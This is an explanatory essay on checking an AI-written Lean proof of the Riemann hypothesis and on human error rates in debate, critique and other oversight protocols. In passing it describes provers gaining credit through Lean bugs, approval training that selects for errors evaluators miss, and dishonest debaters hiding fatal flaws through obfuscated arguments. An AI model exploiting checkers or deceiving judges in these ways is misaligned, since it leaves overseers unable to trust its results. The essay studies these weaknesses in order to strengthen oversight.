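Lean treats each statement as a type of data, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove B, the author applies this function to a proof of A. The kernel checks that the function takes a proof of A and that the author has supplied one, much as a compiler rejects code that multiplies a number by a word.

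This requires no knowledge of the zeta function. The kernel checks every step, including those a human reader might accept because they look familiar. A longer proof takes longer to check, but the check is just as thorough. The newer con-leche checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, while nanoda took 28 minutes.

The kernel is still a program and can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes AI agents as very effective at finding them and links to reports on two episodes in August 2026. The worst kind is a soundness bug, which could let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that some people worried an AI might look for such a bug instead of a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

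A model can benefit from a bug in Lean without looking for one, however. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs from DeepSeek's prover passed only because older versions of Lean could report success without the usual kernel check. Training that rewards any proof that passes will favour such proofs, much as training on human approval favours the errors that people miss.

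Using several independent checkers gives some protection because they are unlikely to share a programming error. Con-leche gives more, because it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's own kernel checked that proof, and a bug in the compiler that built con-leche could still make it go wrong. Breitner therefore also had an AI translate con-leche into another programming language, which uses a different compiler.

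Claude took part in nearly every stage. It worked on the proof, wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and helped both Sutherland and Rubinstein run their checks. If people had relied on Claude alone, agreement between the stages would have been weak evidence. But other developers wrote nanoda and lean4lean, and anyone with about 100 GB of memory can download the raw proof and run the checkers on it. The raw proof is plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with these checks.

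### What was left for people to judge

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena explaining how to assess AI-written Lean code. His four questions are whether the Lean statement means the same as the original theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof depends on a bug in Lean. Software can largely answer the last three, but the first requires someone who understands the mathematics.

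For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is one line long. In words, it is:

For every complex number s, if zeta(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the statement uses "n + 1" to make the excluded zeros start at −2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so the statement excludes that point. A reader must also trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts in Lean and number theory had checked long before there was a proof to assess.

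A huge library could redefine one of these terms and then prove something easier under the same name. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. A list of the proof's assumptions showed only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof did not assume the hypothesis itself or rely on a placeholder for a missing proof.

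The statement is much harder to check when Mathlib lacks the definitions. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false. This reasoning would not work for a theorem that became easier to prove because of a mistaken definition.

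*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out that many people have already examined an imported definition, while nobody may have examined a new one. It also notes that checking whether a simplified formal statement still captures the original claim is informal. So even with a perfectly reliable kernel, the result still depends on human judgment, which has its own error rate.

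About 290 of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of these did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem provides a tiny example. Buzzard gives this version, which Lean accepts as a well-formed statement:

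For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement is false, though it looks right, because natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will reject any attempt to prove it but will accept a one-line proof that it is false, and every step of that proof will be correct. Someone who saw only the name "FermatsLastTheorem" and a successful check could conclude that a computer had refuted the theorem.

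Other mistakes make a false claim provable. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Lean would therefore accept a proof that x − 3 = 0 has a second solution, such as x = 2, although in ordinary arithmetic the only solution is 3.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such mistakes in five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their software raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases it certified a defect, such as a counterexample or conditions that nothing can satisfy. A theorem with impossible conditions is trivially true, because there is no case in which it could fail. The collections overlap, so these counts do not give an error rate.

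*Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a collection of 7,559 formal statements led by Google DeepMind. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, yet contributors have had to correct 291 unfaithful statements. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven of these were still valid problems that were no easier than intended, four could not be proved, and three were weaker than intended.

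The three weak statements matter most to someone who relies on checked proofs, because an unprovable statement will never come with a proof. Three in 100 is compatible with a true share between about 0.6% and 8.5%. The sample also included 34 simple test statements, so the share may be higher for research problems. This is the share of errors among statements that passed review. Calculating the reviewers' false acceptance rate would also require knowing how many bad statements they rejected.

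Wrong statements can be much more common among the conjectures an AI proves than in the whole collection. Suppose 30 of 1,000 open conjectures are easy to prove only because they were formalized wrongly. If a system proves 20 of those and 10 of the other 970, two-thirds of its proofs will be of the wrong statement, even though all 30 proofs are correct. Similarly, when the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* inspect automatic attempts to prove or disprove its statements, they mainly find mistakes in the statements. The attempts are therefore a useful test of the statements, but a person needs to read the statement behind each surprising success before anyone announces it.

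### Seven people write formal proofs

Only one study seems to have measured how well people do this translation with and without AI. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave seven participants six problems with proofs in ordinary language and asked them to write both the statements and the proofs in Lean. Three participants considered themselves beginners and four advanced or expert. Each worked on three problems during a week without AI tools and three during a week when they were allowed to use any.

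Experienced Lean users graded the 42 attempts, counting one as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Access to AI raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points, with a plausible range of 10 to 50. Its effect on time was unclear, and the estimate was so imprecise that AI could have sped people up or slowed them down by 45 minutes per problem. Nobody solved the geometry problem, partly because it required proving that a certain point exists, which seems obvious in a drawing.

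Collins and colleagues did not report separate error rates for statements and proofs, only that a few participants got one right and the other wrong. The distinction matters because Lean warns the user about a missing proof step but not about a missing part of the statement. One problem asked for all solutions of 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15), meaning all x for which 12x and 9 leave the same remainder when divided by 15. The answer is every number of the form 5n + 2. One participant correctly proved that every solution has this form, but not that every number of this form is a solution. Lean could not detect that the problem asked for both.

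The participant who relied most on AI had little experience of Lean or mathematics. During one attempt, this person told a chatbot eight times in five minutes to finish the proof and accepted seven of the results outright. That attempt was the participant's only correct one, and it took about three times as long as average. One person's results prove little, and the study took place in mid-2025, before AI agents could do most of this work themselves. Today's tools would probably raise the success rate, but they would also give people less reason to read the statement closely.

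### When the prose and the code differ

A correct formal proof can also give false reassurance about a written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it confirmed the theorem but not the written argument.

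Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five. They say that the Lean code does not show that the paper is right, but they do not say that the paper is wrong.

Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no prose proof that could contain errors. The problem will return as people and models write explanations of the code. A reader who knows that the theorem is true and that the formal proof is correct may be less likely to notice an error in the explanation.

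### Has anyone validated the proof?

Nobody has validated the 17 million lines by reading them. People validated the theorem's statement, and programs checked the rest. Whether that is enough depends partly on what a proof is for.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can understand and share. An ordinary proof gives readers a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can go through the proof themselves. It also contains ideas they can discuss and use elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians sometimes accept faulty proofs, but add that formal proofs do not eliminate error either.

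The usual reply is that people can know a theorem is true without understanding why. If several independent programs multiply two 50-digit numbers and get the same answer, someone can trust the result without following the calculation. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. He also thought mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million lines of code, and that extracting the ideas would take years.

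The reply is convincing on whether the theorem is true. Surveys on trust in journals and authors showed that mathematicians already believe many theorems whose proofs they have not read. Here a sceptic can rerun the check instead of trusting a referee, but must still trust the software and gains no insight into the argument.

A readable proof doesn't guarantee a quick verdict either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, readers had told Vakil of problems that AI models had helped them find. The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo, because Vakil posted the draft a year earlier than planned.

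De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case about what mathematicians lose. Mathematicians can't learn from a certificate which ideas made the proof work or where else those ideas might apply. Understanding can also help catch a wrong statement, because someone who knows why a theorem should be hard will be suspicious of a trivial proof. This matters more for a statement that depends on thousands of lines of new definitions than for a one-line statement in familiar terms.

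Mathematicians can sometimes both read a proof and formalize it in Lean. Anthropic says that Claude wrote a paper on an earlier partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis, and that two of the company's mathematicians examined it while a colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version.

### What can be put into Lean

Much of current mathematics can now be formalised. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. Anthropic has produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Missing definitions are often the main obstacle. One recent attempt needed more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated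 effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage.

People can also formalise some claims about software, if they can state precisely what the program should do. Con-leche is an example, since "never accepts a proof of a false statement" has an exact meaning. The proof of this claim covers Con-leche's checking method, but not the hardware it runs on.

Ordinary prose is harder to translate into Lean because it is ambiguous. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, in their model of the task, no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text correctly. This worst-case result does not show how often translations fail in practice. But arguments about policy or safety are usually much less precise than mathematics, and they depend on facts that logic alone cannot establish.

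If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a safety assessment, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.3%. Lean could verify that this rule follows from the assumptions that the tests are independent and resemble real requests, but it could not verify the resemblance itself, since an attacker may well try something the testers did not think of.

Policy advice has the same problem with its forecasts, and it often depends on terms such as "fair" or "acceptable risk" that people define differently. Someone could choose a definition and prove a theorem about it, but critics could reasonably reject the definition. A formal version might still be useful because it would list every premise the conclusion depends on, including any the author left unstated. Evaluators would then have to judge those premises by other means.

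## How often evaluators miss errors across the cases

Most arguments written by models will come without a formal proof, so people have to judge them by reading them. The table lists the main cases in which people did this. The last two columns are empty where a study measured only agreement between graders or only overall accuracy.

| Evaluators | Material | Time and help | Ground truth | Flawed but accepted | Sound but rejected |
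|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mathematicians (Inglis and Alcock; Weber) | Proofs of a few lines, mostly by students | No tight limit, no help | Clear mistakes | 0% (0 of 60) | 30% (6 of 20) |
| 18 first-year students (Inglis and Alcock) | The same proofs | No limit, no help | Clear mistakes | 52% (28 of 54) | 39% (7 of 18) |
| 8 students (Selden and Selden) | Four of the same proofs | Interviewer's questions | Researchers' verdicts | 25% (6 of 24) | 0% (0 of 8) |
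| 13 olympiad-level judges (Dekoninck and colleagues) | Models' competition proofs | About 15 a day, official solutions | Graders only | | |
| Authors of the problems (Schmitt and colleagues) | Models' answers to research problems | Own solution beside the answer | Graders only | | |
| Mathematicians (Fang and colleagues) | Models' answers to textbook exercises | Reference solution | Graders only | | |
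| 30 specialist referees (Abouzaid and colleagues) | Models' research proofs, up to 12 pages | Three or four each, mostly in two days | Referees only | | |
| One clinician (*FindTheFlaws*) | Long answers to hard medical questions | No critiques | Other clinicians' verdicts | 56% | |
| 35 educated readers (Wen and colleagues) | A model's arguments about long passages | Three minutes, passage at hand | Answer key | 41% before approval training, 65% after | |
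| 10 computing students (Wen and colleagues) | A model's programs | Ten minutes, could run the code | About 34 tests per problem | 30% before approval training, 48% after | |
| Paid workers (Saunders and colleagues) | Short summaries by people | With or without model critiques | Planted flaws | 73% without critiques, 55% with | |
| 192 non-experts (Recchia and colleagues) | A model's answers on law, medicine and Lojban | Seven minutes questioning the model | Known answers | 62.5% | About 18% |
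| 106 non-experts (Recchia and colleagues) | A model's answers on similar subjects | 20 minutes of online research | Known answers | | |

The false acceptance rates range from 0% to 73%, but the tasks differ too much for a strict ranking. Saunders's workers had to spot one particular flaw, while Recchia's participants chose between two answers, so guessing at random would have given a rate of 50%. The 62.5% rate also includes participants who stayed undecided.

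None of the four projects that graded model-written proofs had ground truth independent of the graders, so the most useful cells are empty. Barkallah and colleagues turned some of First Proof's referee reports into a test for machine checkers, but they kept only 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 sound. This excludes the proofs on which one referee saw a serious error and another did not, which would be the most informative about missed errors.

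### Planted errors in papers and programs

Medical journals have measured how many errors reviewers miss by planting errors in papers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent them to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The reviewers reported an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, so they missed between 67% and 71%. Training some of the reviewers, either face to face or with a self-taught package, had only a slight effect.

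However, reviewers may see more errors than they report. Greenhalgh and Wells wrote letters to *Times Higher Education* in response to an article that cited a similar *BMJ* experiment, in which no reviewer reported more than five of eight planted errors. Greenhalgh, one of those reviewers, recalls stopping after three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wished, but they never asked.

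Stopping at a fatal flaw can't explain the whole result, though it is a good objection to counting errors. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no fatal flaw to stop at, yet Schroter and colleagues report that they found fewer errors than reviewers who did. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported the most commonly caught error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with under 40% of those who didn't.

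As with proofs, reviewers can miss most errors and still catch at least one in most papers that contain several. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of catching each major error, independently of the others, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one in a paper with nine.

Errors also remain in published papers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. They considered 86 of these substantive, or about 1.4 per paper. The checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes the researchers had inserted as a test, so the papers probably contain more mistakes than it flagged. These figures don't measure a false acceptance rate, because a reviewer can notice a small mistake and reasonably recommend the paper anyway.

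The figures for code are less complete. McAleese's contractors caught substantially fewer planted bugs than a model did, and experts in *FindTheFlaws* missed 40% of the errors in arguments about whether a program works. Being able to run the code helps, but the computing students in Wen's experiment could run it and still accepted 30% of the wrong programs even before approval training.

Machine reviewers now catch a larger share of some planted errors than the *BMJ* reviewers did, though on different papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but the experiment did not count false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Three of the stronger systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors, while the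 weakest missed most of even the blatant ones.

### What separates low miss rates from high ones

Expertise in the topic has the clearest effect, judging by the gap between mathematicians and first-year students on the same proofs. But expertise can be narrow. Some graders in Schmitt's project rejected sound solutions because they didn't know a cited theorem, and they could presumably also have accepted a bad citation in the same area.

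How often evaluators miss an error also depends on whether it is a false statement or a gap. A single counterexample can show that a statement is false. One AI solution in First Proof's second batch, to a problem about sums of random variables, relied on a false lemma that it attributed to the literature. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample, and all three recommended rejection, according to Abouzaid and colleagues. Finding a gap requires the reader to know what should be there. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which the experimenter had created by deleting information from a paper.

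Gaps are easy to see in very short proofs, and all eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed the one in argument 3. Evaluators are more likely to miss a gap in a long proof, where one unsupported sentence sits among many that look the same. Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a First Proof solution about matroids, which are abstract models of independence. A required step, that a certain operation reverses a relation, was asserted without calculation or argument.

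No experiment in the table varied length alone, so its effect is harder to isolate. The best hint comes from the automated checkers that Barkallah and colleagues tested, which found about 90% of the errors in competition proofs but, even after eight runs, missed roughly 40% of the known errors in research papers. The papers were both longer and more advanced, and either difference could be responsible. Human readers also have less time for each step of a longer argument unless they get extra time.

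There is little evidence on whether trust in the author leads people to accept more flawed proofs. Neither the experiments with famous mathematicians' names nor Recchia's experiments with non-experts tested this. Trust probably does have this effect when readers can't check the steps, because they have little else to go on.

Finally, errors are harder to catch if some process has already removed the ones people notice. Approval training apparently did this in Wen's experiments, but nothing similar happened to the student proofs. Because that training had faults, it is unclear how large the effect would be in ordinary models.

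### Do results on student proofs apply to AI arguments?

All 20 mathematicians rejected every clearly mistaken proof they read. Experts checking a model's proof may not do as well, because this result depends on conditions that AI arguments often fail to meet. In most of the proof studies, the reader knew more than the author. Every mathematician who read argument 4 already knew how to prove the theorem and could compare the student's attempt with a correct proof.

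Someone reading a more capable system's proof has no reference proof to compare it with and may not know the theorems it cites. The student proofs were also less than a page long, contained muddled notation that hinted at errors, and had not been selected for errors that evaluators miss. Evaluators' perfect record on them should not be expected to last when those conditions change. The clinician in *FindTheFlaws*, judging difficult questions in their own profession, accepted 56% of the flawed answers.

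Students' acceptance of half of flawed proofs is also weak evidence that non-experts will accept about half of flawed AI arguments. People who can't tell good arguments from bad will accept both at roughly the same rate, and that rate depends on how many they expect to be wrong. Students who expect half the proofs to be wrong might accept half, while someone who trusts a model completely will accept all of its arguments.

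A better quantity to carry over is the difference between how often people accept sound arguments and how often they accept flawed ones:

| Evaluators | Accept sound | Accept flawed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mathematicians | 70% | 0% | 70 points |
| 18 first-year students | 61% | 52% | 9 points |
| 192 non-experts with a model | About 82% | 62.5% | About 20 points |

The students and the non-experts were both poor at telling correct arguments from flawed ones, though their tasks differed and the students' 61% comes from a single proof. The non-experts accepted more arguments of both kinds, as expected of people who knew the model was usually right. The weak discrimination therefore plausibly carries over to AI arguments, but the 52% figure does not.

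Several findings about how people read should also apply to AI arguments, because they depend more on the reader than on the author. People overlook steps that need justification, accept steps that hold in a few examples, and describe their own checking unreliably. Experts disagree about how large a gap an argument may contain. A bad argument is harder to notice when its conclusion is true, whoever wrote it. Questions from another person could plausibly help some readers of AI arguments, as they seem to have helped the student who changed her mind about argument 4, but the questioner would need to know enough to ask about the right line.

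### An estimate for three situations

The ranges below estimate the false acceptance rate for one person reading a model-written argument with a single serious flaw, without a formal check or machine critique. They are judgments based on a mixed set of studies, not confidence intervals.

| Situation | Estimated false acceptance rate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, short argument in their own topic | 3–15% | Mathematicians on short proofs; agreement between olympiad-level judges |
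| Expert at the edge of their field | 20–60% | Experts in *FindTheFlaws*; *BMJ* reviewers |
| Non-expert | 50–80% | First-year students; users of a model that is usually right; readers after approval training |

Experts checking short arguments missed no errors in 60 judgments. That would suggest a miss rate below 5%, but the judgments came from only 20 people and three proofs. Even if each person is counted as one observation, the upper limit is 14%. The agreement rate in the Open Proof Corpus implies that a judge misses something like 5% to 8% of flawed proofs if judges' errors are independent, and more if both judges tend to miss the same flaws. Those judges worked quickly, and an expert with one important proof to check could take longer. The range leaves out gaps that people disagree about counting as errors. Including them could easily double the rate or leave it unchanged, depending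 on whose standard is used.

Experts at the edge of their field probably miss between 20% and 60% of errors. The range is wide because few studies put people in exactly that position, and there is little reason to favour the middle of it. Experts in *FindTheFlaws* failed to identify the error in 13% of flawed sentences about Lojban, 41% of those about law and 66% of the flawed medical answers. *BMJ* reviewers missed about 70% of individual errors, but that figure includes errors they saw and didn't list. An unfamiliar research proof seems harder to check than a sentence of Lojban, so the range starts above 13%. It ends below 70% because someone who takes the proof seriously will read it more carefully than a typical journal reviewer.

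The good record of some recent AI proofs doesn't narrow this range. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reviews the scrutiny of ten OpenAI results and finds no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results. It also notes unresolved gaps and incomplete verification, and says that reviewers have not independently reconstructed every informal proof. The clean record could therefore mean either that the proofs are sound and reviewers had no errors to miss, or that reviewers missed an error.

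For non-experts, the lower end of the range comes from the students' 52%. The upper end comes from a stricter reading of Recchia's first experiment, in which only 21% of participants caught the model's error through something they learned in the conversation. People who defer to a model without checking would miss more than 80% of errors. The miss rate should fall below 50% on tasks with an easy independent test, such as running a program, unless the model's errors have been selected to pass that test.

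### What happens when the model tries again

When most arguments are flawed, an evaluator with a moderate false acceptance rate can accept more flawed arguments than sound ones. Suppose a model produces a sound argument 20% of the time, and an evaluator accepts 30% of the flawed arguments and rejects 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 arguments, the evaluator accepts 24 of the 80 flawed ones and 18 of the 20 sound ones. So 24 of the 42 accepted arguments, or 57%, are flawed.

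Now let the model try again each time the evaluator rejects an argument. Every attempt has a 24% chance of ending in a flawed acceptance, an 18% chance of a sound one and a 58% chance of another try. The chance that the process ends with a flawed argument is

0.24 + 0.58 × 0.24 + 0.58² × 0.24 + … = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 57%.

With one attempt per problem, the evaluator accepts a flawed argument for 24% of problems. If the model can retry until an argument is accepted, this rises to 57% of problems, and the model needs only 2.4 attempts on average. The increase occurs because more problems end up with an accepted argument, while the share of accepted arguments that are flawed stays at 57%.

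The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same 20% chance of being sound. Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes retrying worse. In the extreme case, a model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the others. Every attempt at the problems it can't solve is flawed, and the evaluator eventually accepts one. Then 80% of the final accepted arguments are flawed, the same as if nobody had checked. The false acceptance rate could also rise over repeated attempts if the model used the rejections to learn what the evaluator notices.

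If each attempt has a 20% chance of being sound, the evaluator could accept only 2.5% of flawed arguments while keeping the flawed share of accepted arguments down to 10%. That is slightly better than the optimistic end of the estimate for an expert checking short arguments. If the model were right 90% of the time, even an evaluator who accepted every argument would meet the same target.

### What a panel adds

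Asking several people can lower the false acceptance rate. If three readers each miss 30% of flaws, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same flaw only 2.7% of the time (0.3³).

Suppose instead that one flaw in ten fools everyone. Each reader still misses 30% overall, so on the other nine-tenths of flaws they must miss 22.2%, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3. All three then miss

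0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ ≈ 11%.

A fourth reader would cut the panel's miss rate from 2.7% to 0.8% if readers missed errors independently, but only from 11.0% to 10.2% with the shared blind spot. With that blind spot, no number of additional readers can bring the rate below 10%.

The panel also rejects more sound arguments if one objection is enough to reject. Three readers who each wrongly reject 10% would together reject 27%, assuming those errors are independent. Applied to the model that is right 20% of the time, with one attempt per problem, the results are:

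| | One reader | Three, independent | Three, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments accepted | 30% | 2.7% | 11% |
| Sound arguments rejected | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Flawed share of those accepted | 57% | 13% | 38% |

The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured how many flaws fool whole panels of human experts. Among machine checkers, the problem can be large. Fang and colleagues had a model vote eight times on each proof. Mathematicians checked 150 of the proofs that passed all eight votes and found a substantive error in 7.5% of them. If the votes had been independent, that figure should have been far lower. For example, if half the proofs were flawed and each independent vote passed half of the flawed ones and 95% of the sound ones, under 1% of the unanimously approved proofs would be flawed.

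Barkallah and colleagues also found that repeating an ordinary model check on the First Proof solutions barely increased the share of referee-identified errors it caught. One run caught 54%, and a second would have raised the total to 79% if the runs missed errors independently. Their modular method caught 66% in one run and 71% after repeated runs.

Combining different checkers catches more errors than running the same one repeatedly. In Litvak's test, pooling the reports of every system raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. The same probably holds for people, so a panel drawn from different specialities should miss fewer errors than a panel of close colleagues, as long as each member knows enough to follow the argument. But a person relying on the pooled reports in Litvak's test would still have had no warning of the other seven errors.

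## What oversight protocols can ask of a human judge

An expert who misses a third of the flaws in whole arguments may still judge single steps well, and most scalable oversight protocols depend on that ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones where human judgement is reliable. The easier problem differs between protocols, so the human error rate that matters does too.

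| Protocol | What the judge must do | Most important errors | Evidence on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct approval | Read the whole argument and accept or reject it | Accepting a flawed argument | Estimated at 3–15% for experts on short arguments in their own topic, 50–80% for non-experts |
| Critique | Decide whether each alleged error is real | Dismissing real errors, believing invented ones | Most experiments covered only flawed material |
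| Debate | Choose a side, ideally on one narrow point | Siding with the wrong debater | Judges chose correctly 72–88% of the time, mostly on reading questions |
| Splitting a task | Answer many small questions | An error on any part the conclusion needs | Apparently no direct measurement |
| Training for checkability | Accept or reject solutions written to be easy to check | Accepting a wrong solution written to convince | Contractors got worse at this as training went on, in a small pilot |

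Splitting a task makes each judgement easier but requires many more judgements. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes describes a version called iterated amplification. Developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then hands parts of a bigger problem to that model, and the developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together. They can repeat this until one model does the work of a very large team. That model may also reproduce the person's mistakes on the small tasks.

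Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 small answers, all of them correct. If each answer is wrong 0.1% of the time, independently, 63% of such conclusions will depend on at least one wrong answer. Keeping that figure below 5% requires an error rate of about 0.005% per answer. By the 3/n rule, a judge would have to answer about 60,000 test questions without a mistake to demonstrate a rate that low.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

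In debate and critique, another model points the judge to the step it thinks is wrong, so the judge doesn't have to check the whole argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of reaching the flaw, and would have to check 900 steps for a 90% chance. If an opposing model finds the flaw 90% of the time, and the judge recognises it 80% of the time when shown it, the judge catches it 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8) after checking a single step.

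The opponent will also challenge sound steps, either by mistake or because it is rewarded for winning. Suppose the judge wrongly upholds 10% of those challenges. The judge will then reject 10% of sound arguments if each is challenged once, and 41% if each is challenged five times and the errors are independent.

The extra challenges may bring no benefit. Suppose half of all arguments are flawed, and the opponent includes the real flaw 90% of the time whether it makes one challenge or five. In both cases, 23% of surviving arguments are flawed, because the four extra challenges eliminate sound and flawed arguments at the same rate. More challenges improve the result only if they make the opponent more likely to include the real flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a rule that lets debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. They introduced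 it to stop debaters from repeating the same question forever, but it should also discourage pointless challenges.

In theory, a judge needs to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer to a question, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of a suitable debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The proof does not limit how often the judge makes mistakes. A judge with an independent 2% chance of misjudging each of 23 points would make at least one mistake in 37% of debates.

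### Flaws that neither debater can find

The most doubtful number in the 1,000-step example is the opponent's 90%. In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

It can arise because people can know that something is false without knowing where an argument for it fails. By a theorem of Fermat, if p is a prime other than 2, then 2 to the power p − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves remainder 64, so 91 is not prime. This calculation does not give the factors of 91, which are 7 and 13, but anyone can find them. A computer can also quickly show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge, is not prime, but nobody has published its factors.

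A dishonest debater could claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but an honest opponent could reliably say which one only if they could factor the number. The dishonest debater can then split each range again, and the false claim gets harder to find.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works in formal logic for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that both debaters consider about 50% likely, and makes two claims:

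1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Claims 1 and 2 together imply F, which is false. Exactly one of the two claims is false, claim 2 if A is true and claim 1 if A is false, but neither debater knows which. Splitting each claim into two in a similar way gives four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

This is much like the 1,000-step argument, except that the opponent can now only guess. The same judge would catch the flaw less than 0.1% of the time, instead of 72%.

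The judge also can't simply believe a debater who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument. Checking steps at random is unlikely to reveal which argument is flawed, because nearly every step of the flawed one is correct too. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust the factoring argument, since it looks so different from an honest one, but they found no such difference in the physics problems they studied. In their examples of honest arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to favour the honest debater. They consider this probably unreasonable, and none of the measured error rates for human evaluators is evidence against that view.

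Splitting a task has an equivalent problem. In a comment on the post, Barnes explains that someone can split a question into parts that the model cannot answer, and that it may be impossible to tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree.

### An estimator instead of an attacker

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose giving the opponent a different job. Instead of finding the flaw, it estimates how likely each claim is to be true. In outline, the debate goes like this:

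1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim as the new claim. A check in each round compares the estimator's new probabilities with its earlier one.
5. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

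The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors and loses points for predicting it wrongly. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator assigns each one a 90% probability. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. The prover gains little, and the estimator avoids losing without having found the false subclaim.

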